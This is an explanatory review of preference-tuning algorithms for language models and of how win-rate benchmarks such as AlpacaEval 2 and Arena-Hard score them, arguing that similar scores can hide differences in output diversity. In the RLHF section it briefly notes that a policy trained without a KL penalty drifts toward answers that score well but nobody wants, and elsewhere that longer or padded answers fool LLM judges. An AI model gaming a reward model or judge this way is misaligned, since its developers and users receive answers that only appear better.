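# Generalization and output diversity differences behind similar preference-benchmark scores

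## Which training methods are compared, and what does a preference benchmark record?

Preference tuning is a stage in building a chatbot in which developers take a language model that already writes fluent text and train it further on judgments about which of two answers is better, so that its answers resemble the ones people liked. Researchers have published many algorithms for this stage and usually rank them by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to a comparison answer. In careful experiments, several of these algorithms produce models with nearly the same win rate. Interpreting this similarity requires knowing what the algorithms do to a model and how the win rate is measured.

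### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. After pretraining on a large body of text, the model is called a base model. It can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions.

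The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which makes the example answer more probable. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that here means the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

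SFT trains a model only on answers to imitate, while preference optimization also uses answers to avoid. A typical training example for preference optimization has a prompt and two answers, a preferred one $y_w$ (for "winner") and a rejected one $y_l$ (for "loser"). Preference optimization methods differ in how they use these judgments to update the model.

Comparing the methods requires holding the base model fixed, because base models differ a great deal before any tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured two untuned models on summaries of news articles. A judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to the human-written one in 16% of cases, and OLMo-3-7B's in 39%. If they had tuned each model with a different algorithm, that gap would have obscured any difference between the algorithms, so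 they ran every method on both models. The SFT stage and the preference data must also be held fixed. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) gave each method the same two-stage pipeline and the same data. They then searched over learning rates and other settings separately for each method, so that none lost merely because of poor settings.

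### Methods that use a reward model

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, developers train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. It learns from the preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, under which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

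$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

The policy then trains for a high score, minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained without the penalty will tend to produce answers that score well but that nobody would want.

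The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the penalty counts, and its effect is easiest to see in the exact solution of the problem, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, restate in their survey:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces that answer about 22,000 times as often, so the other almost never appears.

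Two algorithms in this family recur in the experiments. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises or lowers their probability in small steps, with a second network (the value network) that estimates how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

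$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative $A_i$. As in PPO, clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing these probabilities, and a KL term keeps the policy close to the reference.

PPO and GRPO are online methods, meaning they train on answers the model produces during training. If the model drifts towards an odd style, the reward model scores answers in that style.

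### Methods that do without one

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the exact solution above and reads it backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward quantity $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. When one subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the preferred answer, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires, it cancels. Write $h(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which says how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The loss is then

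$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big)$$

Training uses no separate reward model and generates no text. The loss includes beta and the reference policy in its log-ratios but has no explicit KL term. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint therefore holds only at the optimum and does not actively restrain the model during training.

The DPO loss has no floor to rest on, since a wider gap between the two answers always lowers it a little further. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces it with a squared error around a target gap:

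$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The loss now penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short of it. A small beta sets a distant target, which lets the model move further from the reference.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on individual answers labeled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. The loss for a desirable answer is $\lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(h(y) - z_0))]$. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy, so $h(y)$ has to exceed this average before the loss becomes small. For undesirable answers, the sign inside $\sigma$ flips and the weight $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$.

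The remaining two methods dispense with the reference policy. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) starts directly from the base model and combines SFT on the preferred answer with a preference term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of not producing it, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term against the imitation term. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses the average log-probability per token, so that an answer gains nothing from its length alone, and asks the preferred answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

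$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are all offline methods in their standard form, meaning they train on a fixed set of judged answers, often written by other models. "Offline" describes the training procedure more than the formula, because one can also run DPO repeatedly, each time on newly judged answers from the current model.

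| Method | Learns from | Online or offline | Reference policy | What beta does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | reward scores | online | yes | weights the KL penalty |
| GRPO | reward scores relative to a group | online | yes | weights the KL penalty |
| DPO | pairs | offline | yes | scales the log-ratios |
| IPO | pairs | offline | yes | sets the target gap |
| KTO | single labelled answers | offline | yes | scales the log-ratio |
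| ORPO | pairs | offline | no | absent from the original |
| SimPO | pairs | offline | no | scales the log-probabilities |

The last column is easy to misread when comparing papers, because a beta of 0.1 serves a different purpose in DPO than in SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also warn that some code libraries use the name "beta" for ORPO's $\lambda$. They add an actual beta to ORPO, which scales the log-odds, so that they can tune ORPO the same way as the other methods.

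### How the benchmarks turn answers into a score

Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so the chat benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that chooses the better of two answers in place of a person. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) first tested this practice systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. However, when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and weaker judges were less consistent. Padding a numbered list with a rephrased copy of itself fooled GPT-3.5 in 91% of trials and GPT-4 in 9%.

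The MT-Bench benchmark has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics, coding and roleplay. In one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge can compare two models' answers or grade a single answer by itself. The MT-Bench scores in most papers are averages of these single-answer grades, with no correction for length.

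AlpacaEval 2 reports a true win rate. The benchmark has 805 single-turn instructions, and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo supplies both the comparison answers and the judgments (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

A benchmark might, for example, ask the tuned model to explain why bread dough rises, and the model writes one answer. The experimenter chooses the sampling settings. *RainbowPO (2024)*, a paper on combining preference methods, used a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.1 and a limit of 4,096 new tokens. A temperature below 1 favors tokens that are already likely. A top-p of 0.1 restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a tenth of the probability, which is very often a single token. The judge therefore receives an answer close to the model's most probable one.

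GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the bread question is already stored. The evaluation software puts the two answers into the judging prompt in random order, and the judge replies with a single token that names the better one. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the software uses the probability the judge gave to each verdict instead of counting a plain win or loss, so the tuned model might earn 0.56 for bread. The raw win rate is the average of 805 such numbers, times 100. GPT-4 Turbo compared with itself scores exactly 50.

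The benchmark then corrects for length, because model builders could otherwise raise their scores by making answers longer. The same documentation reports that a single human matched the majority view of human annotators 65.7% of the time, while a rule that always picks the longer answer matched it 62.2% of the time. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

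Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\big(\Delta\text{len}/\text{std}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term captures the general gap between the tuned model $m$ and the baseline $b$, and the instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. After fitting the regression, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting predictions to get the published length-controlled win rate. The judge's verdict on each prompt therefore affects the win rate only through the fitted coefficients. Suppose that for the bread prompt, the model and instruction terms sum to −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.6, and the tuned model's answer is longer by one standard deviation.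 The length term is then 0.46 and the predicted preference is 56%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the prediction to 45%.

The correction changes rankings considerably. The score of an older GPT-4 version, whose answers averaged little more than half the baseline's length, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected scores are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions (2024)* reports that a single model's length-controlled score moved between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed.

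Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena into some 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and required expertise. They kept 500 prompts, mostly technical problems, taking two from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The tuned model again answers each prompt once, and v0.1, the first version, compares that answer with one from an early GPT-4. Under the default instructions, reprinted in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the judge is to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in both answers, and then weigh their helpfulness, relevance and concision. The judge picks one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It sees every pair in both orders, giving 1,000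 judgments per model, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts these into a win rate with a confidence interval.

Some benchmarks separate models more reliably than others. For 20 leading models of early 2024, Li and colleagues counted the pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap. These made up 87% of pairs on Arena-Hard and 83% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but only 23% on MT-Bench. A tie on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, and even weaker evidence that they are alike.

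None of these benchmarks is new, and their names cover more than one version. AlpacaEval 2 remains the current edition, though its last official leaderboard dates from December 2024, according to the software vendor Klu's glossary page *What is AlpacaEval?*. EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, has its own version of the test, but according to its *alpaca eval* page, that version does not support length control, so its figures are raw win rates under the same name. Arena-Hard has a second version with 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. In the results in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training (2026)*, OpenAI's o3-mini scores exactly 50.0 with no margin of error on the hard prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does the same on the creative ones, which identifies them as the new comparison models. That paper gives scores with and without "style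 control", a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. A 40% on v0.1 is therefore hardly comparable to a 40% on v2. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page shows its last data update in May 2025, but researchers were still using and analyzing the benchmark in 2026. MT-Bench is a fixed set of questions.

Suppose two copies of a base model go through the same SFT, followed by DPO for one and PPO for the other, and both score 40% on AlpacaEval 2. Each score summarizes one judge's preferences on single answers to 805 prompts. Have the two algorithms produced the same behavior?

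## How close are the algorithms' scores when the comparison is fair?

AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, and a different set of 805 would have given every model a slightly different score. Judging whether the algorithms tie requires knowing how large a gap between two models the benchmark can detect.

### What counts as a tie

Suppose the judge's verdicts are plain wins and losses and a model's true win rate $p$ is 50%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the true value, is

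$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will land within 3.5 points of the truth.

The difference between two models' scores contains the errors of both. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, and the scores have to differ by about 4.9 points to pass a 5% significance test. To have an 80% chance of passing, one model has to be truly better by about 7 points. In practice the errors are correlated, because both models answer the same prompts and are compared with the same stored answers, so a prompt on which GPT-4 Turbo did badly raises both scores. If the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.5, a gap of 3.5 points is enough to pass the test. Computing the real correlation requires the verdicts on each prompt, which a table of scores does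 not include.

AlpacaEval's graded verdicts also reduce the error somewhat. The standard errors in *RainbowPO* are 1.4 to 1.5 points for raw win rates between 37% and 48%. They are 0.7 to 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates, because these scores average the smoothed predictions of a regression. With errors of this size, and without the per-prompt verdicts, two raw win rates can reasonably be called "near-equal" if they differ by less than about four points, and two length-controlled win rates if they differ by less than about two.

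Models with nearly equal scores may still differ in their true win rates. If one model has a raw win rate of 40% and another 41%, the first could truly be anywhere from three points better to five points worse. This range only reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Training the same model again with a different random seed also changes its score, and an experimenter can't measure that variation by training each model once.

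### Offline methods with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared offline methods under nearly equal conditions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on UltraChat's roughly 208,000 conversations, then applied eight preference methods to the same pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each method, they tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates and reported the best result.

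Their results for ORPO show how much an unequal comparison can mislead. In a preliminary experiment that used UltraFeedback for both stages, the original one-stage version of ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. They then gave ORPO a separate SFT stage, as DPO has, and dropped the imitation term from its loss. Its win rate rose to 24.1%, so the 8.6-point deficit had come from the pipeline. In the main experiment, tuning the added beta raised ORPO's win rate by another 3.5 points and that of ASFT, a close relative of ORPO, by 8.3 points.

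The table gives the tuned results for Llama 3.2 3B on summarizing Reddit posts and for the 8B model on Arena-Hard. In the summarization task, GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference summary.

| Method | Type | Reddit summaries, 3B (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
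| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On the summaries, seven of the eight methods score within 2.5 points of one another. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise methods are also within 2.5 points, and their confidence intervals overlap, at roughly two points either way. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. SimPO and ORPO score higher than DPO here, but the differences are too small to count against that conclusion.

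The larger divide is between the pairwise and the pointwise methods. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down separately. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, two of the pairwise methods had length-controlled win rates of about 28% and two of the pointwise methods had about 23%, a gap too large to call a tie. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, the split into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest difference between groups on every metric at this size. With the 3B model trained on the same data, the two groups hardly differed.

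The two types differ in how they respond when the log-ratios of both answers shift equally. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $h$, the log-ratio from the DPO loss, is 3 for the preferred answer and 1 for the rejected one. Lowering both by two leaves the gap unchanged, so the DPO loss stays at 0.13. The APO-Zero loss is $-\sigma(\beta h(y_w)) + \sigma(\beta h(y_l))$, and the same shift lowers it from −0.22 to −0.46. APO-Zero training can therefore reduce its loss by shifting both log-ratios together, even though the answers are already in the right order.

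Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that such shifts take up capacity that the model could otherwise use on pairs it still ranks wrongly. The two types would then differ only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because an easy task leaves capacity to spare and neither type does well on a task too hard for the model. Their results fit this pattern, and they report supporting evidence from toy experiments, but they describe the explanation as a hypothesis and limit it to offline training on fixed pairs. The eight methods did not include KTO, which also learns from single answers.

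Even the pairwise methods do not always score alike. When Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one, but SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and another pairwise method only 15.9%. That gap is too large for the confidence intervals to explain. The ranking also depends on how much data the SFT stage uses. With 3% of the UltraChat data, DPO and IPO led, while ORPO and SimPO fell behind ASFT, a pointwise method. Once SFT used about 10% of the data, every method came within 5% of its full-data score.

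The experiments in *RainbowPO* seem at first to be strong evidence that the algorithms' scores are not nearly equal. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant, and trained it on pairs of its own answers that a reward model had ranked. After one pass through the data, the length-controlled win rates were 48.0% for SimPO, 38.0% for DPO, 35.6% for KTO, 34.8% for IPO and 22.9% for ORPO. The model had also scored 22.9% before training, so ORPO gained nothing.

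The gap between DPO and SimPO narrowed after three passes and more tuning. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose to 43.7% and SimPO's to 48.4%. That 4.7-point gap is too large to call a tie, but the raw win rates were nearly equal, at 43.9% and 44.6%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the length-controlled scores were 60.1% and 60.9%, and DPO had the higher raw score. DPO's answers were about a quarter longer than SimPO's, so the two models differed visibly even though their raw win rates were about the same.

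Some changes to the loss seem to help. The method in *RainbowPO*, which adds length normalization and two other changes to DPO, reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, eight points above tuned DPO. Its lead in raw win rate was four points, which is close to a tie. Adding an imitation term to length-normalized DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate by over four points, which agrees with what Gorbatovski and colleagues found when they removed that term from ORPO.

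### Twenty variants of DPO on mathematics

Mathematics benchmarks don't need the judge that chat benchmarks do, because a program can check the answers. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used this to run a larger comparison of about 240 training runs. In the software Li used, the offline methods differ only in their loss function. The runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which had also been through assistant tuning. The training data came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at them. The main measure was accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

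In one part of the study, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five random seeds for each. Average scores ranged from 38.2% for SimPO to 53.9% for ORPO, with DPO at 49.8%. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass a 5% significance test by luck, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With the correction, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

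This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. The scores of the five DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, its average has to differ from DPO's by about six points to pass the corrected test. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would have passed an uncorrected test, with a p-value of 0.013. The experiment rules out large improvements over DPO at this scale but not improvements of a few points, which is as much as most new methods could realistically gain on a chat benchmark.

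The five runs may not have been independent either. Li found that the training software did not use the random seed when ordering the data, and twelve of the twenty variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. After fixing the fault, Li retrained SFT and four of the preference methods three times each at 1.5B. Their ranking stayed the same, but the spread among DPO, IPO and KTO grew from 1.2 to 3.2 points. Li summarizes the effect of the loss function as about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size, but the corrected runs suggest that 1 point is too low.

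Li also ran the variants at default settings, without tuning each one. The settings for SimPO look especially unfavorable. They combine a beta of 0.1 with a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5, and SimPO multiplies beta by the average log-probability per token. To reach the margin, the preferred answer's average has to exceed the rejected answer's by 5, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable. A model that writes sensible text is unlikely to produce such a large gap. SimPO's last place may therefore be due more to the settings than to the method.

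Li's main comparison included SFT and a version of GRPO, an online method. At 1.5B, GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points: 58.0% for GRPO, 54.4% for SFT, 49.1% for DPO and 38.7% for SimPO. The same models scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a set of competition problems, and within 0.47 points on the average of three general benchmarks of science questions and common-sense reasoning.

On the general benchmarks, no trained model scored more than 0.3 points away from the model it started as. Short training on word problems left these abilities almost unchanged under every algorithm, so the similar scores are weak evidence for Li's conclusion that the choice of algorithm hardly matters outside the training task. The benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests, and two models can choose the same options while writing very different answers to an open question. Li did not measure how varied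 the models' answers were.

The most surprising result is that the ranking reversed with model size. At 3B, SFT came first and SimPO last, below even the untrained model. At 7B, SimPO came first and SFT last. Much of this reversal is a matter of format. The strict version of the test accepts only answers in the expected form, while the flexible version looks for the final number anywhere in the text. Li reports both for the 7B models:

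| Method, 7B | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth place, less than one point ahead of SFT, and the spread of scores halves from 9.4 to 4.7 points. Format matters even more at 3B, where the untrained model scores 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. An algorithm's rank in this experiment depends heavily on whether it trained the model to format its answers as expected.

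The 7B runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained the whole model. Li compared the two kinds of training at 3B and found almost no difference, so LoRA is unlikely to have caused the reversal. However, Li did not train the whole model at 7B to confirm this, and several of the 3B results come from a single seed.

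### Whether online methods score higher

Most of the evidence for near-equal scores comes from offline methods. GRPO led in Li's experiment, but this does not show whether it would also lead in chat, because a program could check each answer during training and the lead disappeared on MATH.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, provide a more relevant comparison. They wanted to know whether models write better answers if they first write out a plan. For this they trained models with and without planning, using DPO, PPO and GRPO from the same SFT starting points, with one reward model and about 7,500 real user prompts. The models without planning are ordinary preference-tuned chatbots, and their AlpacaEval 2 scores differ widely:

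| Model before SFT | SFT only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.5 | 37.2 | 50.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.6 | 31.4 | 37.4 | 41.6 |

GRPO beats DPO by 8 to 19 points, far more than sampling error could produce. It also beats DPO on Arena-Hard v2, but by only 1.5 to 7.3 points. PPO usually falls between the two, though it beats GRPO by five points on AlpacaEval 2 when training starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

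Bhaskar and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of answers from the model being trained, so the usual explanation for an online advantage, that offline methods learn from other models' answers, does not fit well here. The settings could account for part of the gap, since Gorbatovski and colleagues changed ORPO's score by nine points without changing its preference term. Bhaskar and colleagues also designed their experiment to compare planning with no planning, not to rank algorithms. But GRPO's lead over DPO is hard to dismiss because it appears with all four starting models.

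If the lead is real, a GRPO model that scores 47% and a DPO model that scores 35% may differ in variety or generalization simply because one has moved further from the SFT model. To isolate the algorithm's effect, an experimenter would have to compare checkpoints with similar scores.

The starting point also affects how well each algorithm works. Bhaskar and colleagues applied the three algorithms to the base models without SFT. From Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO reached 29.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and PPO 19.5%, while DPO stayed at 2.4%. From Qwen2.5-7B, DPO reached 21.7% and PPO only 2.9%. These figures don't show that either DPO or PPO is better in general.

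DPO scored much closer to GRPO in a broader survey. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms in over 3,500 training runs on a 2B model from Google's Gemma family. Each algorithm had the same compute budget, enough to try three values for each of three settings. A 7B judge compared the best version of each with the SFT model on 200 prompts. On a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO won 69% of comparisons, GRPO 68%, PPO 59% and IPO 51%. On Reddit summaries, GRPO won 75%, DPO and IPO 69% each, and PPO 58%.

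With 200 prompts, two scores in this range must differ by more than nine points to pass a significance test, so GRPO and DPO are not significantly different on either task. PPO trails both by nine or ten points on the dialogues, which is borderline, but on the summaries it trails DPO by 11 points and GRPO by 17. The judge was right about 70% of the time, which adds uncertainty. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, so their results show that the DPO loss can score about as well as GRPO when it receives fresh answers, but not how standard offline DPO would have done. IPO's drop from 69% to 51% between the two tasks is larger than most of the gaps between algorithms on either task.

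PPO's weak results contrast with older work. Spangher and colleagues cite experiments by Ivison and colleagues in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks, and in which larger reward models and synthetic preference data also improved performance. Gorbatovski and colleagues list a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, among the works that exposed the limits of offline methods. Li objects that these studies each covered only two or three algorithms, and that such comparisons often mix the effect of an algorithm with that of its implementation.

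Developers at the time saw a small advantage from PPO. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post about preference training, reports that switching to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points to the overall score. Using a 70B reward model to train a 13B model improved only some benchmarks. The PPO models did well on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but the post calls them "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" and cites them as a reason not to trust AlpacaEval scores blindly.

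## Why can two models with the same win rate behave differently?

A model can score well on AlpacaEval and still seem unhinged to its developers, as those PPO models did. A win rate is an average over prompts and answers, so models that behave very differently can have the same win rate. Writing the win rate as a formula shows which differences change it.

### The win rate as an average

Let $D$ be the distribution of test prompts. For a prompt $x$, the tuned model $\pi$ writes an answer $y$, a comparison model $\pi_0$ writes $y'$, and the judge prefers $y$ with probability $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$. The raw win rate is

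$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

On AlpacaEval 2, $D$ is a list of 805 prompts with equal weight, and $\pi_0$ always gives its stored answer. Averaging over the comparison answers first leaves each possible answer with a fixed score $s(x,y)$, its chance of winning:

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, s(x,y)\Big]$$

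The scores $s(x,y)$ do not depend on the model under test. Each of the model's probabilities enters the sum once, multiplied by a constant, so the win rate is linear in the policy. If the model moves an amount of probability $\delta$ from answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, its expected score on that prompt changes by

$$\delta\,\big(s(x,y_2) - s(x,y_1)\big)$$

When the two answers are equally likely to win, the change is zero, however large $\delta$ is.

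Suppose two models are given a prompt for a short story. Model A always writes the same story, which wins 70% of the time. Model B picks uniformly at random from 100 stories, each of which also wins 70% of the time. Both models have a 70% win rate on this prompt. If each model writes ten stories, model A produces one distinct story. For model B, any particular story has a $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%, chance of not appearing, so the expected number of distinct stories is $100 \times (1 - 0.904)$, or about 9.6.

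Even a million more judgments of single stories would not separate A and B, because their true win rates are exactly the same. In other inconclusive comparisons, the problem is often that the experimenters collected too few judgments, as Lee argues in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026).

The stories don't need exactly equal win rates, either. If half of B's stories won 70% of the time and the other half 69%, B's score would be 69.5%. AlpacaEval 2 cannot detect a half-point gap. Its length-controlled score comes from a regression and is not strictly linear, but the example still holds for that score if all the stories have the same length.

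The formula also doesn't account for similarities between a model's answers. A model might open every story with the same sentence about rain, but the judge can't detect this because it reads one prompt at a time. The win rate therefore measures neither per-input diversity (how much several answers to one prompt differ) nor cross-input diversity (how much answers to different prompts differ).

Because win rate is linear in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, a model that gives a single best answer to each prompt can always reach the highest possible win rate. A varied model can match it only if its answers are exactly tied for best. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three answers, where people like two almost equally and strongly dislike the third. Ideally, a model might give the two good answers about equally often, but one that only maximizes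 reward gives the very slightly better one every time.

The same thing happens with problems that a program can check. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that when training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a policy that always writes the same correct solution and a policy that spreads evenly over all the correct solutions both earn the maximum reward. Which one a model learns therefore depends on other parts of the training process, which can narrow the model's output.

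### Scoring several answers at once

A and B no longer tie once the score depends on two or more draws together. The chance that two stories from the same model differ is $1 - \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$, which is 0% for A and 99% for B. This formula squares the probabilities, so it is not linear in them, and no set of fixed scores for single answers can reproduce it.

A score can reward variety without measuring it directly. Suppose 60% of readers like only story P and 40% like only story Q. With one draw, a model that always writes P satisfies 60% of readers, while a model that writes P 60% of the time and Q otherwise satisfies 52%. If each reader instead sees two draws and is satisfied when either one suits, the model that always writes P stays at 60%, but the mixed model rises to 76%, the highest rate possible here. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*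 (2026) proves a more general result for an objective of this kind, in which several possible reward functions each favor a different answer. With two or more draws, the optimal policy spreads over the answers that the most probable reward functions favor.

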